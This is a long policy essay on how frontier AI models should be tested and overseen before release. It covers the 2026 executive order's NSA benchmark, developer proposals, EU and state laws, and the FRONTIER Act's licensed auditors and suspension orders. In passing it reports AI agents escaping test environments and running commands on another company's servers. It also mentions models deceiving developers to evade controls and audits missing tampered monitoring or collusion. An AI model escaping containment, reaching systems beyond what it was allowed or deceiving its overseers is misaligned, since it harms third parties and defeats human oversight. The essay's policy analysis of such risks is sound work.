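The benchmark is a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The agencies must also set the capability level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order contains no compute figure and no public definition. It leaves out biology and loss of control, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but had only ordinary hacking skills would not qualify.

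The director of the NSA decides which models are covered. The director must consult others in the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense), as well as the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser and the head of CISA, but none of them has a vote. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

The framework lets a developer ask whether a model still in development meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules that protect the developer's trade secrets and guard against leaks. The developer can also work with the government to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who will get the model early.

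The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to selected banks and power companies on 1 October. Officials could have it from 1 September. From 1 October, the banks and power companies could use it to find and repair flaws in their systems before attackers have anything similar. The order does not say how long this head start should last. It also sets no minimum for the government's access, so a developer could offer three days without contradicting the text.

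Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so a developer can decline to take part without breaking any rule. The order also does not specify what should happen if a model turns out to be dangerous, and the detailed framework that might do so remains unpublished.

Frazier and Rozenshtein defended this design when the president appeared to have dropped it. They argued that without a settled process the government would still get involved, but through back channels and on terms that varied from case to case. They warned that after a serious AI-enabled cyberattack, a White House under pressure would improvise, which they called "a recipe for overreach". The June restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models came a few weeks later, before the agencies had finished the framework. The restrictions fit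 that warning, though they also suggest that a voluntary process on paper does little to restrain an administration that wants to act.

The most basic weakness of voluntary testing is that careless developers have the least reason to take part. Frazier and Rozenshtein concede that participating developers release their models later than competitors that don't participate, and that officials who help choose the trusted partners can favor some companies over others. The Congressional Research Service adds that major developers may decline to take part, that the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and that the review may be too short to find the problems. Storing sensitive details of many models in federal systems would also make those systems an attractive target for spies.

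### Who sets the standard and who applies it

The order also gives one agency two jobs that are usually kept apart. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a proposal by Mingyan Liu, objects that the NSA helps write the benchmark and then decides on its own which models meet it. Nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake, which could delay a developer whose model is harmless or let a dangerous model be released without the precautions it needed. The secrecy may also put developers off, because they cannot see what the agency tests for or whether it treats their competitors the same way.

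As a remedy, Liu proposes giving the testing to federally funded research and development centres. Universities or non-profit bodies run these centres with government money. Examples include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The centres already do classified work on cybersecurity and machine learning. Their contracts limit what they can do for anyone but the government, so they do not depend on AI companies for money.

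The agencies that now write the benchmark would continue to do so. When a developer volunteered a model, the Defense Department would assign a centre, and the developer would give that centre access directly. The centre would test the model in an isolated environment, keep full logs, and send a classified report stating for each standard whether the model exceeds the threshold, falls short of it, or the result is undetermined. The NSA director would then use the report to make the final decision. The Federation of American Scientists suggests budgeting $30–75 million for the first year and $20–50 million a year after that.

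The government already buys cloud computing in much this way. Under a programme called FedRAMP, independent assessors test a company's cloud service and write a report. An official at the agency that wants to use the service then decides whether to accept the risk.

The proposal solves only part of the problem. The centres would be independent of the developers but not of the Defense Department, which sponsors them and to which the NSA belongs. The NSA would also keep its role in setting the standard and its sole power to apply it. But people who do not make the decision would write a technical report, so a director who ignored the evidence would at least have to do so despite a written record. A centre under another department would be more independent. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes one for the Commerce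 Department, to work alongside CAISI, though it emphasizes exports as much as testing.

Liu also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for trusted partners, because early access to a powerful model is a commercial advantage as well as a responsibility. CISA did not publish clear membership criteria when it set up a group to share information about cyber threats in 2021, and the first members were mostly big cloud and security companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Its advisory committee later told it to explain how others could join. A rural hospital or a small water company probably needs early warning more than these firms do, and is less likely to know whom to ask.

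### A required test without a veto

OpenAI's proposal, published on the day the president signed the order, goes further. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before developers could release them to the public. It would test what the model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains in the finished product. The law would also specify when a new version needs a new test, so that developers could keep releasing small updates.

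Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the system, publish the findings and explain how it had responded. OpenAI wants several sources of expertise "rather than a single institutional gatekeeper". To put some pressure on developers, it would bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not been through a recognised evaluation.

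The law would set a deadline for each evaluation. If CAISI missed it for any reason, such as a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan concludes that the requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI has the capacity to test their models, and would constrain them least when the agency is busiest.

A simple example shows how much the deadline matters. Frazier and Rozenshtein mention a recent three-month period in which companies released six models, or about one every 15 days. Suppose models keep arriving at that rate, CAISI has one team able to test them, a full evaluation takes 30 days, and the law allows 30 days from each model's arrival. The team starts on the first model immediately. The second arrives on day 15 and is due on day 45, but the team is busy until day 30 and could not finish it until day 60. The third arrives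 on day 30, just as the team becomes free, so it can be evaluated in time. If this pattern continues, three of the six models reach the public without a complete evaluation, even though testing is mandatory and nobody has broken the law.

Khan suggests a different default, such as a time-limited extension. In the example, if every model had to wait its turn, all six would get a full test, but the sixth would wait 105 days. A second team would remove the problem, but money alone may not provide one. Khan notes that a draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI. Running the tests takes relatively little computing power, and she expects the main difficulty to be hiring scarce experts whom companies can pay far more.

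Even a test that finishes on time could not block a release under OpenAI's proposal. A developer could learn from CAISI that its model gives real help with biological weapons, publish that finding, and release the weights the next day. It would risk its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit. Khan thinks disclosure and liability are workable for most of what the proposal covers, but are the weakest part of the design where the harm could be catastrophic. She also sees the case for leaving out a veto, since a veto would let a single government censor decide what a company can release to the public.

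OpenAI admits that CAISI is not ready. Its proposal would first build up the agency's staff, authority and access to classified computers, and make testing compulsory later. The proposal would also override state laws on the same risks, which Congress could easily do at once. Khan worries that if Congress did so before CAISI had working methods, California's rules would lapse with nothing functional to replace them. Some of those methods may take years to develop, because researchers have not agreed on how to measure loss of control or how much AI is speeding up its own development.

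### Approval before release

Under approval regulation, delay instead keeps the model off the market until the regulator has finished. The developer also has to show that the model is safe, whereas in the weaker versions the government has to find a problem. Mark and Scher describe three American precedents. The FAA certifies the design of an aircraft and all its parts. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) follows a drug from laboratory research through clinical trials to its review, and keeps monitoring it once it is on sale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires one permission to build a reactor and another to operate it. For AI, a regulator could similarly require permission to train a model, to offer it through an API or to publish its weights.

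Amodei prefers the comparison with aircraft. He wants the government to block or reverse the release of a model that fails its tests. His company's framework is more cautious than that sounds. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, so a rich laboratory with no sales would not escape. An agency could act on four grounds:

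- the developer has not completed and published the required reports;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer's own assessment or the independent one found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on further releases until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. Anthropic suggests several ways to prevent abuse of these powers. One is to require the agency to go to court for each remedy. Another is to let it act only on one of the four grounds, not on its own opinion of the risk.

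This differs considerably from the licensing of medicines. A developer would not need approval before release, and the evaluator could be a private body, though Anthropic hopes that a government agency will eventually be able to do the work. If officials may not rely on their own assessment, classified knowledge is an advantage only when the government is the evaluator. Anthropic has given up some of the protection of an approval system to limit how officials could use such a system.

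A full approval system would need an act of Congress. Mark and Scher, who favour such a system, explain that since *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022 the Supreme Court has required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance. They have no doubt that AI licensing is such a question. NIST, which houses CAISI, has no power to penalise anyone. The 2023 Biden order relied on the Defense Production Act, a law for securing military supplies, and they think a licensing scheme based on it would probably fail in court. If they are right, section 3(c) of the 2026 order gave up a power that the president did not have.

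Once Congress had acted, the agency would have to write rules. The White House budget office can take up to 90 days to review the draft of a significant rule. The public then usually has 30 to 60 days to comment, or as long as 180 if the rule is complex. The agency has to respond to the comments, and the budget office can take another 90 days to review the final text. With a 60-day comment period, that comes to 240 days, not counting the time the agency needs to draft the rule and respond to comments. A separate law on government paperwork can add more than 200 days before an agency may send the same questions to ten or more companies, and a change to the safety tests might require new questions. The models the agency had in mind would be out of date by the time it finished.

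Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the AI regulator from much of the usual rulemaking process. Congress could waive the comment period, or set deadlines so short that the usual reviews cannot apply. Existing law already has exceptions for military matters and for "good cause", but courts read the good-cause exception narrowly, and a judge struck down the federal mask mandate for public transport partly because health officials had misused it. Constitutional challenges could delay the regulator further.

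Faster regulation has a drawback, because public comment and the duty to give reasons take time but, as Khan points out, help protect a regulator from capture by the companies it oversees. An AI regulator would depend on those companies for expertise more than most regulators do. Drug approval, by contrast, is thorough but slow. In the same essay in which he calls for AI regulation, Amodei complains that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process. By his account, AI models could barely write a line of working code four years before he wrote the essay.

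### Making the order's design mandatory

Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argues in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight, but Stopped at the Trailhead* that Trump's order already contains the framework of a workable regime but mistakenly leaves it voluntary. In her summary for the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, she highlights the order's benchmark, which is meant to measure when a model has become dangerous. She considers this a sounder basis for oversight than training compute, the starting point of the 2023 Biden order.

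There are good reasons for Congress to make this testing compulsory. It could build on the order, which already names the agencies, the measure and the procedure for access. A compulsory version would also reach the developers least likely to volunteer. But it would still cover only cyber capabilities unless Congress added other dangers, and Congress would have to decide what follows from a bad result.

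Secrecy would also become a bigger problem if testing were mandatory. A company can accept a secret test if it is free to withdraw, but if failing could delay a product worth billions, it would go to court. According to Mark and Scher, the court would expect evidence for the criteria, consistent use of them and a reasonable explanation of why this model failed. The NSA could hardly provide that in public. It might show the material to a judge and to company lawyers with security clearances, but it would still need to have kept a record. Liu's research centres would therefore matter more under a mandatory law than under the present order, because their reports would give the court something to review besides the NSA's own claims.

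## The case for developer testing with disclosure and outside audits

Under President Trump's order, officials can have a new model for at most 30 days before trusted partners receive it. The developer has worked with the model for months, keeps earlier versions for comparison and can repeat a test whenever something changes. Many people conclude that developers should do the testing. In return, developers should publish their methods, report serious incidents and let independent experts check their work.

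### Access, skill and speed

A developer can test a model during training and before its own staff start using it, while a check tied to public release comes later. Developers also employ many of the people who know how to run such tests and, as Khan notes, can pay them far more than the government can.

A test written into law also goes out of date. Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, argues that AI "moves faster than any law can keep up with". Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, adds that the model itself may stop being the right thing to regulate, since customers adapt models and build software around them. He would leave the technical choices to licensed specialists. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark argued for such "regulatory markets" in April 2023. In their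 proposal, the government sets the goal and licensed private regulators compete over how to reach it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that publishing test results is not enough. Companies have good reasons to keep some details secret. A full description of a filter that blocks questions about pathogens, for instance, would help people get around it. But outsiders who read only the public version cannot tell exactly how the company ran a test, or whether it softened a bad result. Other industries solve this problem with auditors who see the confidential material and publish conclusions that others can rely on. Some of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that already test models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in the market they propose.

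### What developers must already do

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to evaluate it using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. These duties have applied since August 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

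A company that signs the Code of Practice writes a safety framework and, before releasing a model, sends the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards. It must consider four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. The company chooses the tests but must justify them, and it must normally also bring in independent evaluators. It can skip the independent evaluators if the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed, or if it searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

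Under the Code, a company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of a model's weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. A company that does not sign the Code must show that it meets Article 55 in some other way.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework describing how they decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, protect the weights and use outside evaluators. The law does not prescribe any test. If a company's framework commits it to testing a new model's biological skills before staff can use the model, skipping that test breaks the law, but a competitor that made no such commitment could skip it legally.

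California also requires a transparency report with each new frontier model. Every frontier developer must describe the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and explain what role outsiders played. They send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Frontier developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

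SB 53 defines incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model or unauthorised access to its weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. If an AI agent broke out of a test environment and entered another company's systems without hurting anyone, the developer might not have to tell the state. It would have to if, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, the agent had deceived the developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely.

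New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect on the same day. From 2028 it will also require large developers to undergo annual independent audits. The law firm Morrison Foerster says Illinois is the first state to require this.

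So in all three states, the developer chooses the test and the state enforces the developer's own promises. The laws also differ in the dangers they cover. Brundage and colleagues found that the California and New York laws fully cover information security but only partly cover misuse and unintended AI behaviour. Neither law covers harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. The EU's Code partly covers those harms and fully covers the other three areas.

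### What an audit can establish

Brundage and colleagues, including coauthors Ball and Ramakrishnan, want auditors to examine the whole company. An accurate audit of one product can still give people false reassurance about the company. For example, the public chatbot may have excellent safeguards while engineers use a more capable model with wider permissions and fewer filters. The company may switch on a new tool a week after the audit, or protect its API well but leave the weights on a poorly secured server.

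The paper defines four levels of assurance to show how much confidence an audit deserves, based partly on the auditor's access to the model. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. Gray-box access adds some of the model's internals, and white-box access covers everything, including the weights.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor can still miss | Rough cost |
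|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an API, with filters on and off; some internal documents | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; anything the company hides | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months at least | Gray-box access; samples of training and testing logs; staff in several departments | Secret training runs; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
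| 3: high | Several years | White-box access to all models; any decision or process; continuous monitoring | Deception that involves tampered monitoring or collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At the first level, an auditor might report that it tested a system through an API for three weeks and found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At the second, the auditor would also repeat some of the company's own tests, check that the audited model was the one customers were using and look at records of how the company decided to release it. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They describe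 the fourth as "treaty-grade", because rival countries might need it to check each other's promises.

In January 2026, only the first level was achievable. The authors expected the second to become feasible by mid-2026. They thought the third might be possible in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would bring disclosure, audits and licensed auditors into federal law. It would sort developers into tiers, each with all the duties of the tier below.

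The FRONTIER Act would require every frontier developer to publish a report with each new or substantially modified model, including any risk assessments it had carried out and their results. Developers would have to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred. Unlike California's law, the bill counts loss of control as a critical safety incident even when nobody is hurt, which is relevant to the escapes of AI agents in 2026. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office, cosponsor Representative Erin Houchin mentions an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week.

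A large frontier developer would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it had done so. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for the framework. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result. The developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

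Very large frontier developers, the top tier, would have to hire a licensed auditor, called an independent verification organization (IVO). The IVO would check whether the developer follows its framework and judge whether the framework and the developer's safeguards are adequate. King compares the two tasks to marking an essay, where a glance shows whether the student answered the question but judging the argument takes much longer.

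The IVO would report at least every six months, sending its findings to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time so that the developer could not have them softened first. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it would respond, and the IVO would have another seven to say whether the response is adequate. If new information undermined an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have seven days to report it. These duties would also cover models the developer uses only internally.

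The bill does not itself require a developer to follow the IVO's recommendations. A developer could answer on time, get an unfavourable opinion and continue as before, unless the Commerce Department wrote a rule requiring corrective action, which the bill allows.

IVOs would also apply an unusual standard. They would judge safeguards adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. On a simple reading, a model with expected benefits of $50 billion and a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage would pass, because its expected damage is only $10 billion, though few people would call it safe. The standard also requires auditors to estimate a model's economic benefits. Safety testers have no particular training in this, and developers will always be able to offer an optimistic estimate.

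### From an auditor's finding to a suspended model

Suppose an IVO discovers that a developer's newest model, already in use by its engineers, can attack electricity networks without human help, and that the developer's monitoring would not stop it. A catastrophic risk, as the bill defines it, is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending". The IVO decides that its finding qualifies, and the steps could then run as follows:

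- **Day 0:** The IVO reaches its conclusion.
- **Day 3:** The 72 hours run out, and by now the IVO must have referred the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.
- **Day 5:** The Secretary serves the developer with a provisional order suspending all use of the model. It takes effect immediately.
- **Day 8:** Congress must have a copy of the order.
- **Day 15:** The developer asks for an expedited hearing on the last day allowed.
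- **Day 45:** The Secretary must have held the hearing and ruled on it.
- **Day 50:** The provisional order expires after 45 days. The Secretary issues a final order just in time.
- **Day 140:** The final order expires after 90 days, unless the Secretary makes a new finding and renews it for up to 90 more.

The Secretary would normally have to warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem before issuing the provisional order. In an emergency, the Secretary could skip that step by explaining in writing why there was no time. A provisional order would need only a preliminary judgement, while a final order would need a written finding with supporting facts and, if the Commerce Department has published relevant test methods, a technical assessment that applies them.

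This timetable is tight for the government. If the developer waits until the last day to request a hearing and the Secretary takes the full 30 days to rule, only five days remain to issue a final order. If the Secretary misses that deadline, the suspension lapses, and the Secretary cannot issue another provisional order against the same activity unless the facts have materially changed. But the bill sets no deadline for responding to the IVO's referral, so the Secretary could leave it unanswered.

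The wait for a court is the hardest part for the developer. Except on constitutional claims, no judge could review the provisional order until a final order replaced it. The developer could then sue in the federal district court in Washington, DC, but the suspension would continue unless the court decided otherwise. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. An order would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model, but it could not recover weights that people had already downloaded.

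The procedure would also protect developers, because it would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not act by phone call or stretch another law to cover the case, as critics say they did in June. They could still restrict a model by citing a different reason, such as a danger that is serious but not imminent.

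### Who pays the auditor

A very large developer would choose and pay its own IVO. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies in the same way, and the agencies gave top ratings to mortgage securities that later collapsed. King expects competition to reward good work, since no developer wants a verifier known to be slow or incompetent. But a developer also has reason to avoid strict verifiers, and avoiding slow ones will often mean avoiding careful ones.

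The small size of the market makes this worse. If six developers shared four IVOs, the average IVO would have one and a half clients, and losing one would cost it two-thirds of its business. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw their income from several sources, but few could do so by auditing only the largest developers. The bill would give an IVO access close to the paper's third level of assurance, but at that level they insist that the money come from someone other than the audited company.

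The bill addresses this mainly through licensing. Applicants would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing their methods and their staff's qualifications. The Commerce Department would write the detailed rules on conflicts of interest. The department would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer ignored. An IVO that kept quiet about a problem would therefore risk its business, which is a stronger incentive to report problems than reputation alone.

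The threat of revoking a licence is less convincing if only two or three IVOs exist, because losing one could leave several developers with nobody to assess them. Lawsuits would add little pressure because the bill protects IVOs from almost all claims over a catastrophe, although Fathom praises the idea of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes". Victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence.

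The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how independent the IVOs are and whether there are enough of them. It could recommend changes but not impose them. Brundage and colleagues propose a stronger overseer, an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the board that has overseen American accounting firms since the Enron scandal. They also suggest waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors.

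### A shortage of auditors

There are few organisations to license as auditors. When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers. Assessments were voluntary, a few developers accounted for most of them, and few evaluators looked at how companies make decisions. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI models among the first audits at even the lowest level.

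The biggest developers can probably afford audits. The top tier begins at $10 billion of AI spending over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year, and a $5 million annual audit would be 0.15% of that. But auditors lack people who understand frontier models and do not work for the companies that make them. King hopes the new market will attract former engineers from AI companies, insurance specialists and staff from government safety institutes. Some would probably come, though every evaluator who left a government institute would weaken that institute.

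The duty to hire an IVO would begin up to a year after the Commerce Department licensed the first one able to take on work. If no applicant qualified, the duty would never begin, and officials would have to choose between licensing weak auditors and leaving the largest developers with only the compliance audit.

### Good compliance with a weak framework

A compliance audit alone has limited value because a developer that promises little can pass easily, while a more ambitious one risks a public failure. California's law has the same problem. A large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, so its lawyers have reason to keep the framework vague. The developer can also lower its standards if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't prevent this, although disclosure lets critics see it and a developer may care what customers and investors think.

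The FRONTIER Act addresses the problem by setting minimum requirements for frameworks and, in the top tier, by having the IVO judge adequacy. Both depend on the new Under Secretary, who would have 180 days to write rules on frameworks, IVOs and which changes to a model or framework count as significant. According to Mark and Scher, ordinary federal rulemaking can take 240 days or more. The Under Secretary would also have to license IVOs, read every incident report and advise the Secretary on emergency orders.

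The bill creates this office in a single line of its definitions. It authorises no budget and no special pay for technical experts, and the Under Secretary could collect fees only to cover the cost of a public register of large developers. The Great American AI Act, an earlier draft from the same sponsors, authorised $100 million a year for CAISI through the 2029 fiscal year and gave it a role in licensing auditors. King wants Congress to fund CAISI generously but thinks that can happen outside this bill. The funding would help with test methods, but someone would still have to decide which auditors should get a licence.

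With private auditors, the government therefore needs less expertise of its own, but its officials must still be able to tell a good evaluation from a poor one to license evaluators sensibly. The bill gives the most labour-intensive work to companies and auditors but leaves some of the hardest judgements to an office that has no staff yet.

### State laws and the bill's prospects

The bill would also stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind of statute the clause is aimed at, so it appears to cover existing laws despite the word "new".

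If the clause does cover these state laws, its limit on state rules would apply as soon as the bill became law. Large developers would then have up to a year to publish a federal framework, and the Commerce Department would have up to 180 days to set up a system for receiving incident reports. In the meantime, a developer that had been legally required to follow its framework in California could have no such duty anywhere in the United States. Congress could fix this by keeping the state laws in force until the federal duties begin.

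Preemption was the most disputed part of the earlier draft, and more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against it. The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) concluded that Congress should not pass that draft but that a version with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. The sponsors narrowed the preemption, and King reports that LawAI's Charlie Bullock then called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

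Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. One of them, Suhas Subramanyam, pressed for a committee to amend and vote on it in September. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that, after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, he also wanted to add rules on containing AI systems. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the bill as pending, with no action since it was introduced and referred to two House committees on the same day. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

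## The case against government control of releases

The FRONTIER Act would let officials suspend a model only by following a set procedure. Opponents of government control over releases distrust even that power, or the control that the White House already exercises without a set procedure. They agree on little else. Some want no compulsory check before release. Others accept that the most capable models should be checked but object to officials deciding case by case. Dean Ball, for example, wants published standards and licensed auditors.

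### Harm depends on use

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a model often lacks the context needed to distinguish criminal requests from legitimate ones. Their example is phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into giving away a password. The attacker may ask a model to collect details about employees from social media, pick out likely targets and write a persuasive email. Marketing departments make similar requests. The criminal purpose is apparent only in the attacker's own software, which combines the results. A model that refuses such requests is less useful to honest users, but one that fulfils them also helps attackers. Officials who test a model before release don't have this context about its future users either.

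Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put the main defences where attacks arrive. Email filters, browsers that block malicious sites and staff training work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. To prevent biological attacks, they would screen orders for synthetic DNA and restrict access to dangerous materials.

This argument is convincing for phishing and fraud, but less so for a model that can break into a well-defended network by itself. Security firms have lawful uses for that skill too, so a test isn't enough to decide whether the developer should sell the model, but hospitals and power companies can learn from the result what they are about to face.

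The argument also assumes a user with bad intentions, but when an AI agent exceeds its instructions, nobody has misused it. Narayanan and Kapoor call a catastrophe of this kind speculative, because they expect an unreliable system to show its faults in minor work before anyone trusts it with more important work. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July and ran commands on live servers at Hugging Face. The fault appeared in a test, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, but the models still reached another company's computers. A government check at release would not have prevented the escape, because it happened during OpenAI's own evaluation.

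### Resilience, liability and criminal law

Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative is resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. A ban on release relies on a single barrier. If someone steals the weights or training becomes much cheaper, that barrier fails, and a country that relied on it has little other protection. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor propose using AI to find weaknesses in schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices, and paying security experts who report flaws in systems outside the technology industry.

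Opponents of government control cite precedents in software security. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have found flaws on a scale no human could match, and defenders have gained the most because they had better access to their own systems. However, Claude Mythos Preview found many flaws that remained after years of such tools, which is a reason for caution about this comparison.

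Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a government measure needs a stronger justification the more of three conditions it meets: it acts on predicted harm, it burdens people who are not responsible for that harm, and it bypasses the normal process of making law. They consider voluntary testing before release fairly mild and say it could help by giving defenders time. The June restrictions on Anthropic's models meet all three conditions. A licensing law passed by Congress would meet only the first two, because elected representatives would have voted for it.

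Two older tools, liability and criminal law, already place the burden closer to whoever caused the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor think liability suits AI better than advance restrictions do, though they admit that causation is often uncertain and that the threat of lawsuits can discourage development. A hospital suing over an attack on its network might have to show which model the attacker used and that a rival model would not have worked. An example from criminal law is a bill that Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995. It would at first have made it a crime to put any bomb-making instructions on the internet, but the version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. A similar law for AI would not punish developers unless they meant to help with a crime, but it would do little about attackers whom the police cannot identify or reach.

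In practice, governments have done little to build resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan concede this and blame the difficulty of ordinary policymaking in the United States. Resilience needs money from Congress and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a company. Executive Order 14409 directs agencies to expand defensive tools and to help state and local authorities get them. But much of the work falls to CISA, and Michelle Nie, commenting on the order for the security think tank CNAS (2026), points to the agency's diminished budget.

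### Delay and the people who repair software

Restrictions on a model also keep it from cybersecurity defenders. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, organised a letter against the June restrictions, and nearly 150 security leaders signed it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories argued that because Chinese open-weight models were only months behind, the restrictions did nothing except take the best tools from defenders.

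Lifting the restrictions only partly solved the problem. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, the security specialist Katie Moussouris complains that Anthropic brought the model back with stricter filters. When a coding or debugging request trips a filter, a weaker model answers it, and routine coding and debugging are most of what defenders do. She expects other American developers to copy these filters to avoid being singled out. She recalls that American export controls in the 1990s treated strong encryption as a weapon, so browsers shipped with weak encryption and attackers took advantage.

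The best reply is that defenders need the better model before attackers get it, and for long enough to use it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5* points out that if both sides get the same model on the same day, attackers can do a lot of damage before anyone finishes patching. Suppose a new model finds a flaw that a water company needs 60 days to repair, and an equally capable open-weight model will appear in 150 days. If the company and the public get the new model together, attackers have 60 days to exploit the flaw. A 60-day head start would let the company finish the repair before attackers get the model. But holding the model back for a year would gain nothing more, because attackers could use the open-weight one from day 150.

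So the case for delay supports a short head start for defenders, but not an open-ended hold. Even a head start helps only the defenders who receive it. Moussouris expects that most organisations, including many with the weakest security, will never qualify for Mythos, the version with fewer restrictions.

Delay also costs developers money. Ball, in *What Should Be Done*, explains that they recover much of a model's cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up. If that period lasts four months, a 30-day hold takes away a quarter of it unless competitors face the same hold, and foreign ones do not. An essay in Lawfare reports that the Japanese laboratory behind Sakana Fugu Ultra advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and argues that the United States lost trust abroad because of the June ban and will find it hard to regain. Ball also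 worries that nobody would build data centres costing $100 billion each to serve only a hundred approved companies.

Longer testing also has a technical drawback. Ball thought some of the filters on Anthropic's Fable were too strict, but he expected the company to improve them quickly by watching how large numbers of people used the model. A small group of vetted partners can't supply that evidence.

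### Open-weight models from abroad

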